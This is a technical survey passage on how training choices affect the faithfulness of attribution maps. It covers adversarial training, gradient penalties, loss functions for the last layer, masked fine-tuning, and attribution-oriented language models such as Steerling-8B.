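| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
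| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| | With smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Imagenette | Standard | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| | With smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training cost about 10 points of accuracy on the two sets of small images and 25 on Imagenette, where it bought little robustness and hardly any sparsity. It made the maps more stable when the researchers added random noise to the images, and smoothing made them more stable still. (This agrees with the curvature bounds described under activation functions.)

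Stability relative to the output got worse. ROS looks for the nearby image $x'$ with the same predicted class for which the attribution $a$ changes most compared with the logits $z$:

$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \big(a(x) - a(x')\big) / a(x) \right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|, \, c\big)}$$

The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and the small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. Unlike the stability tests that *Rethinking Robustness* criticizes, ROS accounts for the change in output. Bhusal and colleagues conclude from the higher scores that explanations can fluctuate while the logits barely change.

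ROS could rise after adversarial training without the maps becoming any less stable in absolute terms. Adversarial training is meant to keep the output steady under small changes, which shrinks the denominator in the ROS formula. It also creates many scores near zero, where a move from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100 percent change even though it would be invisible on the map. The paper doesn't report the numerator and denominator separately, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase reflects a real defect.

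Smoothing lowered ROS in every case, but never to the level of standard training. On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient's score fell only from 2.55 to 2.54. Other filters gave mixed results. A mean filter reduced the Imagenette score to 2.52, which is better than standard training. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter improved the plain gradient's score to 10.01 but worsened that of Integrated Gradients from 9.19 to 11.94.

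Bhusal and colleagues also showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and one about whether it made them trust the classification.

| | Standard | Adversarial | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
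| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Students often called the standard maps too noisy and the adversarial ones sharper but incomplete. These ratings measure only plausibility.

### Tests of faithfulness on real images

The ROAD columns show the study's results on faithfulness. ROAD deletes the pixels with the highest attribution scores, fills the gaps with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, and averages the drop in the network's performance. Adversarial training raised the ROAD score in three of the six comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it slightly in two.

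Even the three gains are hard to interpret, because Edin and colleagues showed that unnormalized deletion scores favor networks that rely on fewer features. Adversarial training concentrates the gradient on fewer pixels, so its ROAD scores should rise whether or not the maps become more faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that deletion tests in general are also sensitive to the size of the deleted regions, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the true one.

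*EvalAttAI* tried to avoid deletion. Its test repeatedly adds a tenth of the attribution map to the image and records how fast accuracy falls. This favors the plain gradient, because small changes alter the output fastest in the gradient's direction. The paper compared a standard ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions. Across six attribution methods and four datasets, none of the three was consistently easier to explain, although the Bayesian network did best with the plain gradient.

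Neither robust network was trained adversarially, so these results are only indirect evidence about adversarial training. *EvalAttAI* also describes a 2022 study by Nourelahi and colleagues that examined adversarially trained networks, but that study's deletion and insertion results contradicted each other.

### Feature leakage

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the most informative. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two new datasets, one containing only the top $k$ percent of pixels and the other only the bottom $k$ percent. They then trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels. A positive difference means the top pixels carry more information about the class.

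For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever $k$ was below 40 percent, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive and grew with the attack budget. As with ROAR, one weakness of this test is that the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class. The test also measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used.

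Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative pixels are known in advance. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed, uninformative pattern. Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

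Shah and colleagues propose feature leakage as the explanation, meaning that an image's gradient also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other images. When they placed the digit in the top block of every image, the gradients of standard networks highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting where each input has $d$ blocks and the class signal appears in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random. In this setting, a ReLU network with one infinitely wide hidden layer has an optimal solution whose gradient is equally large on all of the first $d/2$ blocks, whichever one holds the signal. Training should approach this solution if it converges.

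A small example shows why adversarial training helps. Suppose each input has a signal of 1 or −1 in one of five positions and zeros elsewhere. A network that adds up the five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) everywhere. But an attacker who can change each number by 0.35 can turn a sum of 1 into 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and flip the answer. A robust network could first set numbers within 0.35 of zero to zero, move the others 0.35 closer to zero, and then add them up. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0.65, the worst attack reduces it only to 0.30, and the gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Shah and colleagues observed the same change of pattern in trained networks, using ten positions, five of which could hold the signal, and an attack limit of 0.35.

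The gradient of the simple sum correctly shows that a signal in any of the five positions would change the output. But a reader of a heatmap wants to know what the network responded to in this image. Input×Gradient would show this correctly for both networks here because the empty positions are zero. It would be less reliable on BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains a pattern.

### Off-manifold robustness

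Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns, and researchers often picture them as a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. A slight turn of a bird's head moves an image along this surface, while a little random speckle moves it off. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain the cleaner gradients by robustness to small changes that move an image off the surface.

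For very small random noise, the share of a network's squared response that comes from noise off the surface provably equals the share of its squared gradient that points off the surface. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the surface runs along the first axis, both shares are 16/25, or 64 percent. A network that ignores changes off the surface therefore has a gradient that lies along the surface, which makes the gradient look more like part of a real image.

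A gradient penalty applies equally to sensitivity along the surface and off it, but a classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell real images apart, so reducing it there raises the classification loss. Training should therefore reduce sensitivity off the surface first, since doing so doesn't raise that loss.

Their experiments with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 fit this account. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, to estimate which changes to an image stay on the surface. As they strengthened the robustness term, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the surface and kept most of their accuracy. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity to changes along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients most resembled real image structure when the term was at intermediate strength, so more robustness does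 not always give better maps. The pattern was similar for adversarial training, gradient penalties and training that averages over noise.

The similarity score in these experiments compares the gradient with that of an image generator, using a measure designed to match human perception, so it is weak evidence of faithfulness. In a more relevant experiment, Srinivas and colleagues added an uninformative letter "A" to images of handwritten digits, then put noise on either the letter or the digit. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the robust network was much less sensitive. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces this behavior. They also point out that if every part of an image is informative, even an ideal classifier's gradient will highlight everything.

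### A better description or a different network

When adversarial training makes an attribution map cleaner, the attribution may describe more accurately how the network reaches its output, or the network may now use features that people recognize. According to *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), the prevailing hypothesis is that robust networks learn features closer to those of human vision.

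BlockMNIST supports the first reading. Judging by the blanking test, both kinds of network relied on the digit, but only the adversarially trained networks had gradients that showed this. The test checked predictions, not logits, so it could have missed a small influence from the other block, but a small influence wouldn't explain why the standard networks' gradients highlighted the two blocks about equally.

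For photographs, the second reading probably accounts for much of the change. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by several points or more at the usual perturbation budgets, and an attacker must now alter features that people can see to change the answer. A standard network is sensitive to faint patterns that look like noise, which is why attacks on it succeed, and its noisy gradient may describe that sensitivity accurately. A developer therefore can't use the clean map from an adversarially trained copy to explain the standard model in deployment, because the two may reach the same answer for different reasons.

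Adversarial training also controls the network's behavior only within the attack budget. A typical budget for ImageNet is 4/255 of the pixel range, while deleting a patch can change a pixel by most of that range. A gradient that reliably predicts the effect of changes within the budget could still mispredict the effect of deleting a patch. Comparing standard and adversarially trained versions of one architecture on the IDSDS would be a fairer test than ROAD.

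### Penalizing gradients directly

If adversarial training works largely by shrinking gradients, a developer could add a gradient penalty to the loss and skip the attacks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) trained an ImageNet model this way in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. It estimated the gradient's size from how much the loss changed when the input changed slightly, which takes less computation than differentiating through the gradient.

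In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) penalized the sum of absolute loss gradients, scaled by $\epsilon$, as in the first-order formula above. They started from a pretrained Swin transformer and used a budget of 4/255. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the gradient map and the edges in the image.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per batch | Correlation with edges |
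|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.75 | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 1.85 | 0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% | 2.94 | 0.56 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8% | 35.0% | not given | 0.61 |

The penalty gave 92 percent of the robustness of adversarial training in 63 percent of the time per batch, and its maps followed edges equally well. Both methods lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points. Bhusal and colleagues lost 25 points on Imagenette with a budget only a quarter as large, but much of that loss probably came from how they trained the network, which started from scratch.

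The method depends on smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached 16.9 percent accuracy with ReLU and 60.3 percent with GELU. Adversarial training worked about equally well with either. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every kink, so training lacks a reliable estimate of how a change to the weights will affect the penalty. The need for smooth activations isn't much of an obstacle, since replacing ReLU with GELU seems to do little harm to attribution.

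In the last row, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the gradient of the class logit to point toward the image's edges, without penalizing its size. That alone produced considerable robustness, so the network's behavior did change. It also produced the maps that followed edges most closely, but because the training rewarded this. None of these experiments tested faithfulness, and a map that outlines the object is weak evidence of it when the training objective rewarded outlines.

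### Language models

All of these experiments used image classifiers, and it is unclear whether the results carry over to text. Developers do use adversarial training on language models, but nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. One alternative is to let the attacker move each token's vector by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. To first order, this adds

$$\epsilon \sum_t \|g_t\|_2$$

to the loss, where $g_t$ is the gradient for token $t$. By the same reasoning as for pixels, such a penalty should favor models that respond to few tokens. This is a prediction from the formula, and the image experiments can't confirm it.

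*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect limited gains from adversarial training. It calls an attribution faithful only if the scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions and training has prepared the model for those interventions. Gradient methods fail this standard because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, while people care about larger ones, such as removing a word. Adversarial training prepares a model for tiny changes. To make attributions predict the effect of removing words, a developer would have to train the model on texts with words removed.

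## Loss function, output layer and training on masked inputs

Developers train most classifiers with softmax cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the differences between the logits. Networks that make identical predictions can therefore have different logits, and attributions of those logits can contradict each other. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this problem, as does training the last layer with a loss that scores each class separately. The second method also makes heatmaps much better at locating objects, though better localization is weak evidence of faithfulness. Masking random parts of the inputs during training barely reduces accuracy and makes the effect of removing a patch or word a more reliable measure of its importance.

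### Why softmax leaves attributions underdetermined

The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \ldots, f_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Neither does the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the number can differ from image to image. Adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g$, but doesn't change the predictions, the loss or the gradient of the loss. The loss therefore doesn't constrain how such shifts relate to the content of the image, as *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward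 Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes.

The last layer of most classifiers is linear. It multiplies a vector of features by one weight vector per class, so adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally. The table shows an example with two classes and features (2, 1). Its attributions are Input×Gradient scores for the two features.

| | Original weights | After adding (−1, 2) to both |
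|---|---|---|
| Weights, first class | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Weights, second class | (0, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Logits | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Attribution of the first logit | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Attribution of the difference between the logits | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

The shift is zero for these features, so the logits also stay the same. For features (1, 1), both logits would rise from 1 to 2, but both probabilities would stay at 0.5. The two networks are the same classifier, yet the first logit is attributed entirely to the first feature in one network and entirely to the second feature in the other.

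Both attributions are faithful to the logit they explain. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the first logit by 2 in the original network and leaves it unchanged in the altered one, which matches the scores. A test that compares scores with drops in the logit, as the IDSDS does, would rate both as perfect. But the single-logit attributions fail to describe the decision, because in both networks deleting the first feature lowers the probability of the first class from 0.73 to 0.27, and deleting only the second raises it to 0.88.

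Changing the scale of the logits does not affect the IDSDS, but a shift shared by all the logits can. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that deletion tests track probabilities or accuracy instead of logits, but probabilities depend on the network's calibration. Ranking patches by how much their removal reduces the difference between two logits would avoid both problems.

### Explaining the difference between two logits

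Subtracting one logit from another cancels any shared shift, so the last row of the table is the same for both networks. The attribution (2, −1) also describes the decision correctly. Deleting the first feature turns the first class's lead of 1 into a deficit of 1, and deleting the second widens the lead to 2.

Several methods work this way. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) explains why a model predicts one class over another using the difference between their weight vectors, and *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the difference between their logits. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) does the same with a method related to Grad-CAM. With many classes, someone has to choose what to compare the target class with. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) subtracts either the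 mean of the other logits or a smooth maximum in which the largest logit counts most. The choice affects the explanation, because the features that distinguish a husky from a wolf differ from those that distinguish it from a typical ImageNet class.

In practice, training constrains the shared vector. The cross-entropy gradients for the class weight vectors of a linear last layer sum to zero, so ordinary gradient descent never changes the average of those vectors, and weight decay shrinks it toward zero. When the average is zero and biases are ignored, each logit equals its difference from the mean logit. A standard network's single-logit attributions are then unintentionally contrastive, but they compare the class with the average class rather than with its closest rival.

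### Before or after the softmax

Another way to remove the shared shift is to explain the probability instead of the logit. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) generally favors this. If a feature raises every logit equally, the prediction does not change, and the gradient of the probability is correctly zero, although the gradient of the logit can be large. However, probabilities saturate, so their gradients almost vanish when the network is nearly certain. The paper therefore suggests logits for methods that rely on a single gradient, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that average gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients.

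Rearranging the softmax derivative shows what saturation does:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c (1 - p_c) \Big( \nabla f_c - \sum_{k \neq c} q_k \nabla f_k \Big)$$

Here $q_k$ is rival $k$'s share of the probability not assigned to class $c$. The bracket is a contrastive gradient that gives the most weight to the likeliest rivals. The factor in front is about 0.0001 when $p_c = 0.9999$, but it multiplies every pixel's gradient equally, so it shrinks the values in a heatmap made from one gradient without changing their pattern. In a path method the factor varies along the path, so the points where $p_c$ is far from both 0 and 1 dominate the result. Explaining the log-odds, $\log(p_c / (1 - p_c))$, instead of $p_c$ removes the factor. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends log-odds for a related task, tracing a language model's outputs to its training data, because their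 gradients do not shrink for tokens that the model predicts confidently.

Hesse and colleagues compared attributions computed before and after the softmax on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. Computing them after the softmax lowered the IDSDS of almost every method on both networks. However, the IDSDS compares attributions with drops in the logit, which favors attributions of the logit. An attribution that correctly marked a patch as evidence for a rival class would score lower for doing so. The result therefore shows that pre-softmax attributions better predict changes in the logit, but not that they better explain the choice of class.

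*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses logits as the target for gradient and path methods, and probabilities for the Grad-CAM family. The difference between the two targets shrank as the number of classes grew.

### Changing the loss for the last layer

Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\sum_c \Big[ t_c \log \sigma(f_c) + (1 - t_c) \log\big(1 - \sigma(f_c)\big) \Big]$$

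The target $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns one logit into one probability. Adding the same constant to every logit changes binary cross-entropy but not softmax cross-entropy. For example, with logits of 2 for the correct class and 1 for the other, adding 3 to both raises binary cross-entropy from 1.44 to 4.02 and leaves softmax cross-entropy at 0.31.

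*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters for attributions. The researchers took image networks, some already trained by others and some they trained themselves, froze them, and trained a new last layer on ImageNet with one loss or the other. The frozen networks had been trained with ordinary supervision, with CLIP, or with one of three methods that learn from unlabeled images (MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO). They included standard ResNet-50s, vision transformers and B-cos networks, whose units favor inputs aligned with their weights. The researchers applied about ten attribution methods and scored most of the maps with the grid pointing game, which measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph in a grid.

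The table shows the results for layer-wise relevance propagation on standard ResNet-50s.

| Pre-training | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, binary | Grid score, softmax | Grid score, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75.5% | 75.6% | 9% | 32% |
| MoCo v2 | 67.5% | 66.9% | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 70.1% | 69.3% | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 71.2% | 70.6% | 52% | 92% |

For CLIP, changing the loss raised the grid score from 19 to 51 percent. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every row of the table, and the networks being compared differ only in one linear layer. Gairola and colleagues conclude that the training of this layer affects attributions more than the pre-training does. This fits the results for the three self-supervised networks, but the supervised network scored far lower than those three with either loss.

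The gains were larger still for B-cos networks, where the supervised network's own maps went from 15 to 87 percent. But Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on standard self-supervised networks. In vision transformers, one method that passes relevance back through attention gained 4 to 16 points, and two others gained between 0.4 and 5.3. A second test measured the share of attribution inside a box around the object. The new loss raised this score in 9 of 12 cases on standard ResNet-50s, and usually changed it by less than two points on vision transformers.

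One experiment in the same paper shows why such scores can't establish faithfulness. Gairola and colleagues added the same vector to each class's weights in a network's last layer, as in the example with two features. The original and altered layers give the same probabilities for every image, but their maps scored 65.7 and 11.9 percent on the grid test. A developer could make a network's heatmaps look better this way without changing its predictions. An auditor can guard against this by explaining differences between logits.

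The results on deletion are weaker than those on localization. The deletion test removed the least important pixels first and measured how stable the prediction remained. The binary loss usually made predictions more stable for B-cos networks. For standard ResNet-50s, only layer-wise relevance propagation improved consistently, and the other methods gave mixed results. These comparisons would be hard to interpret even if the results all agreed, because they involve unfamiliar images and two layers with different confidence.

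The binary loss has a good argument in its favor regardless of these tests. Under it, a logit fully determines the probability of its class, so an attribution of the logit explains something definite. Gairola and colleagues hypothesize that shift invariance explains the better grid scores, but it may not be the main reason, since gradient descent tends not to change the shared vector. The binary loss also penalizes a high logit for any absent class. Under softmax cross-entropy, a photograph of a wolf can produce a husky logit of 8 with little loss if the wolf logit is well above it, whereas the binary loss would penalize the 8 heavily. This penalty alone could make positive evidence more specific to each class. Comparing the binary layers with contrastive attributions of the softmax layers would help separate the two explanations.

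With the text classifiers in the B-cos language model study, the binary-style loss did better on the masking test but slightly worse on the grid game, which is a reason for caution.

### Small nonlinear last layers

A linear layer can only add up the frozen features, and features learned without labels may not separate the classes cleanly. Gairola and colleagues replaced the linear layer with two or three B-cos layers, which made up about a tenth of the network's parameters. The next table gives results for standard ResNet-50s trained with the binary loss and explained with Integrated Gradients.

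| Pre-training | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, three B-cos layers | Grid score, linear | Grid score, three B-cos layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 66.9% | 71.3% | 69% | 83% |
| BYOL | 69.3% | 72.1% | 83% | 85% |
| DINO | 70.6% | 73.1% | 70% | 89% |

Accuracy and localization improved together, which is unusual among the designs researchers have tried. Ordinary nonlinear layers also raised accuracy, but on ImageNet they often lowered the grid score, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain the better maps. The researchers attribute them to the pressure toward alignment in B-cos layers. Using these layers is among the changes that take the least compute, because the large frozen part of the network needs no retraining, but nobody has shown that it makes attributions more faithful.

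### Training logits to describe the data

Shared shifts can make a logit's gradient look like anything, yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks still make some sense. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because $e^{f_c(x)}$ acts as a rough, unnormalized estimate of how common the image $x$ is among images of class $c$. The gradient of the logit then points toward more typical images of that class, and it looks more structured the more closely the estimate matches the real data.

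They tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They trained one version with score matching, a penalty that improves the match between the estimate and the data, another with a penalty that worsens the match, and a third with a plain gradient penalty. To check the match, they changed random images step by step to raise one class's logit and measured how often a separate classifier recognized that class.

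| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Worsened match | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The researchers then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's average color and tracked accuracy. The networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and the network whose score match had been worsened kept the least. This fits the hypothesis, but the regularized networks may simply tolerate damaged images better. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore repeated the test on the standard network alone, using each of the four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to remove. The gradients of the two regularized networks did better than the standard network's own.

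They read this as evidence that score matching makes gradients more explanatory. The result also casts doubt on the test, because a gradient computed on a different network can't reveal anything specific to the standard one. The test probably rewards finding the object, which any accurate classifier needs to do. Score matching also lowered accuracy by almost six points, while the simpler gradient penalty did about as well and lowered it by 1.4 points.

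### Missing patches in convolutional networks and transformers

Deleting a patch shows how much a network relied on it only if the network treats the gap as missing information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that a standard ResNet-50 does not. They removed 16×16-pixel squares from ImageNet photographs by blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping the matching tokens for a vision transformer of similar size. A convolution needs a complete grid of pixels, but attention accepts any number of tokens and each token carries its own position, so a transformer can process an image with parts left out.

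When the researchers removed half of each image at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because it was responding to the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was missing, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original ones. The transformer usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class. For the transformer, blacking out squares worked less well than dropping tokens, but much better than it did for the ResNet.

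Adversarial training and mixed-image augmentation don't explain why the transformer did better. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a similar bias, and neither of the main networks was trained with mixed-image augmentation such as CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another.

The bias can make an attribution method useless. LIME removes random sets of regions from an image and fits a linear model that predicts the logit based on which regions remain. The model's weights are the attribution. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 sets per image. They ran LIME on the ResNet with eight colors for the removed regions, and the top regions for any two colors agreed little more than random choices would. They then removed the top-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. On the ResNet, its own LIME attributions did no better than random ones or the transformer's. On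 the transformer, its own attributions clearly did best, followed by those from a copy trained with a different random seed.

Training can fix this. Retraining the ResNet with half of the squares blacked out at random made its predictions much more stable, and its own LIME attributions then beat the alternatives. Retraining the transformer in the same way changed little.

Attribution methods that don't remove patches can be unfaithful on a transformer even if it tolerates missing patches. Hesse and colleagues found that most methods scored lower on a ViT-B/16 than on a ResNet-50 or VGG-16, even after fine-tuning all three models for the IDSDS. This gives auditors of vision transformers good reason to prefer methods that drop tokens over methods that rely on gradients.

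### Fine-tuning on images with one patch deleted

Fine-tuning for the IDSDS is a milder version of the same repair, since it deletes a single larger patch from half of the training images. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns give accuracy on images missing the patch whose removal does the most damage.

| Network | Intact, before | Intact, after | Worst patch missing, before | Worst patch missing, after |
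|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 70.6% | 30.8% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.9% | 41.9% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 78.8% | 46.9% | 57.5% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 72.1% | 36.4% | 46.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4% | 82.7% | 57.9% | 64.6% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 75.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |

Only three of the eleven networks that Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned lost accuracy on intact images, by at most 0.7 points. The small gains in other networks may come from the 30 extra epochs of training rather than from the deleted patches. Fine-tuning raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on images with deleted patches by 12 points, which suggests that much of the accuracy an ordinary ResNet-50 loses to a black square is lost because the square is unfamiliar. The remaining 23-point drop is a better estimate of what the patch contributed.

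Fine-tuning made the test more trustworthy, but it lowered the single-deletion scores of most attribution methods on the ResNet-50. The earlier scores partly reflected the network's reaction to unfamiliar images, so the drop doesn't mean that the attributions got worse. Still, there is no sign here that masked training makes gradient-based attributions more faithful. Only occlusion, which measures the effect of removal directly, clearly benefits.

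### Masked fine-tuning of language models

For text, models such as BERT and RoBERTa already have a mask token that stands for a missing word. But their pre-training typically masks only about 15 percent of the tokens, and fine-tuning on complete texts may erase what a model learned about the mask. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also mask tokens during fine-tuning. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and mask that share of the tokens at random.

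The experiments used two sizes of RoBERTa and 16 classification datasets, with five runs each. Masked fine-tuning did not lower performance on complete texts, whereas training only on masked texts did, and often failed to converge. When every token was masked, only the length of the text remained, so the best a model could do was roughly to guess the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning matched that baseline, while models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. Masked fine-tuning took up to about twice as many epochs, and some runs of the larger model failed on two artificial question-answering sets.

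To measure faithfulness, the researchers masked the top-ranked tokens in steps, recomputing the attribution after each step, and compared the fall in performance with the fall from masking random tokens. The table gives the area between the two performance curves in percent, where zero means that an attribution is no better than chance.

| Attribution method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Questions about short stories (bAbI-2) |
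|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Plain gradient (size only) | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Occlusion, one token at a time | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Beam search looks for the masking order that degrades the model's output fastest, keeping the ten best partial orders at each step. It accounts for redundant words, which masking one word at a time misses, but a text of 50 tokens requires up to about 25,000 passes through the model. Input×Gradient did worse than chance on film reviews, perhaps partly because LayerNorm makes its scores cancel out.

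Occlusion and beam search have an advantage in this comparison because they use the same operation as the test, and beam search also optimizes the test score itself. As with the IDSDS, this advantage is less of a problem when the model has learned to handle the deletions.

Madsen and colleagues also claim that masked fine-tuning makes gradient-based attributions more faithful, but they could not test this directly because their measurement is invalid on models trained without masking. Instead, they compared their results with those from an improved version of ROAR. On film reviews, unsigned Integrated Gradients scored 45.3 with their method and 32.9 with ROAR, on a scale relative to an ideal attribution. Given ROAR's known flaws, the difference may come from the measurement rather than the model.

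The method works for classifiers built on masked language models, but most current systems generate text and have no mask token. The researchers suggest that a developer could add a mask token by masking random tokens in the input and still training the model to produce the original text. Steerling-8B, a language model designed for attribution, also uses a mask as its baseline.

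## Language models designed for attribution

Most evidence on design choices comes from image classifiers, but two groups have trained language models from scratch to make their outputs easier to attribute. Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, built Steerling-8B. Its training includes text with missing words, so removing a word still leaves a familiar kind of input, and its last layer divides each logit among concepts, many of them labeled. Steerling-8B scores somewhat below similar models that used more compute, and most of the evidence about its attributions comes from Guide Labs. OpenAI trained small transformers in which almost every weight is zero, so that researchers can trace some behaviors to a few internal components. Training these models takes far too much compute for them to compete with ordinary ones.

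### Making a missing word familiar

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the ones before it. They rarely see text with gaps, so a prompt with a word removed is unfamiliar to them. Steerling-8B is instead a masked diffusion model. During training, a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 sets the probability that a mask token replaces each token of the text. The model then predicts the originals:

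$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the masked text, $M$ is the set of masked positions and $x^i$ is the original token at position $i$. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in, beginning with the position where it is most confident. Each token can depend on its whole block and on all earlier blocks.

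The model thus learns to treat the mask as carrying no information. Madsen and colleagues had trained classifiers to do this by masking tokens during fine-tuning, and Guide Labs extended the method to pre-training. When the company later trained the model to follow instructions, it masked users' messages as well as the model's answers, so that the model would stay familiar with prompts containing masked words.

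Too much masking made the model worse. Guide Labs raised the typical masking rate from 20 to 80 percent during pre-training. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. Guide Labs then tried two ways of training the finished model on another 10 billion tokens. Masking rates around 80 percent left its MMLU score at 28.0 percent, while rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent raised it to 41.6 percent. The model can therefore learn the mask without the heavy masking that lowered its scores.

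### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs' technical report on Steerling-8B, sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first is agreement: the scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a tolerance $\xi$,

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the measured change in the logit of token $y$ and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the scores imply. If a word's score is 2.0 and masking it lowers the logit by 1.7, the error is 0.3, which is acceptable for $\xi = 0.5$ but not for $\xi = 0.1$. The other condition, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the inputs or internal states that the interventions produce.

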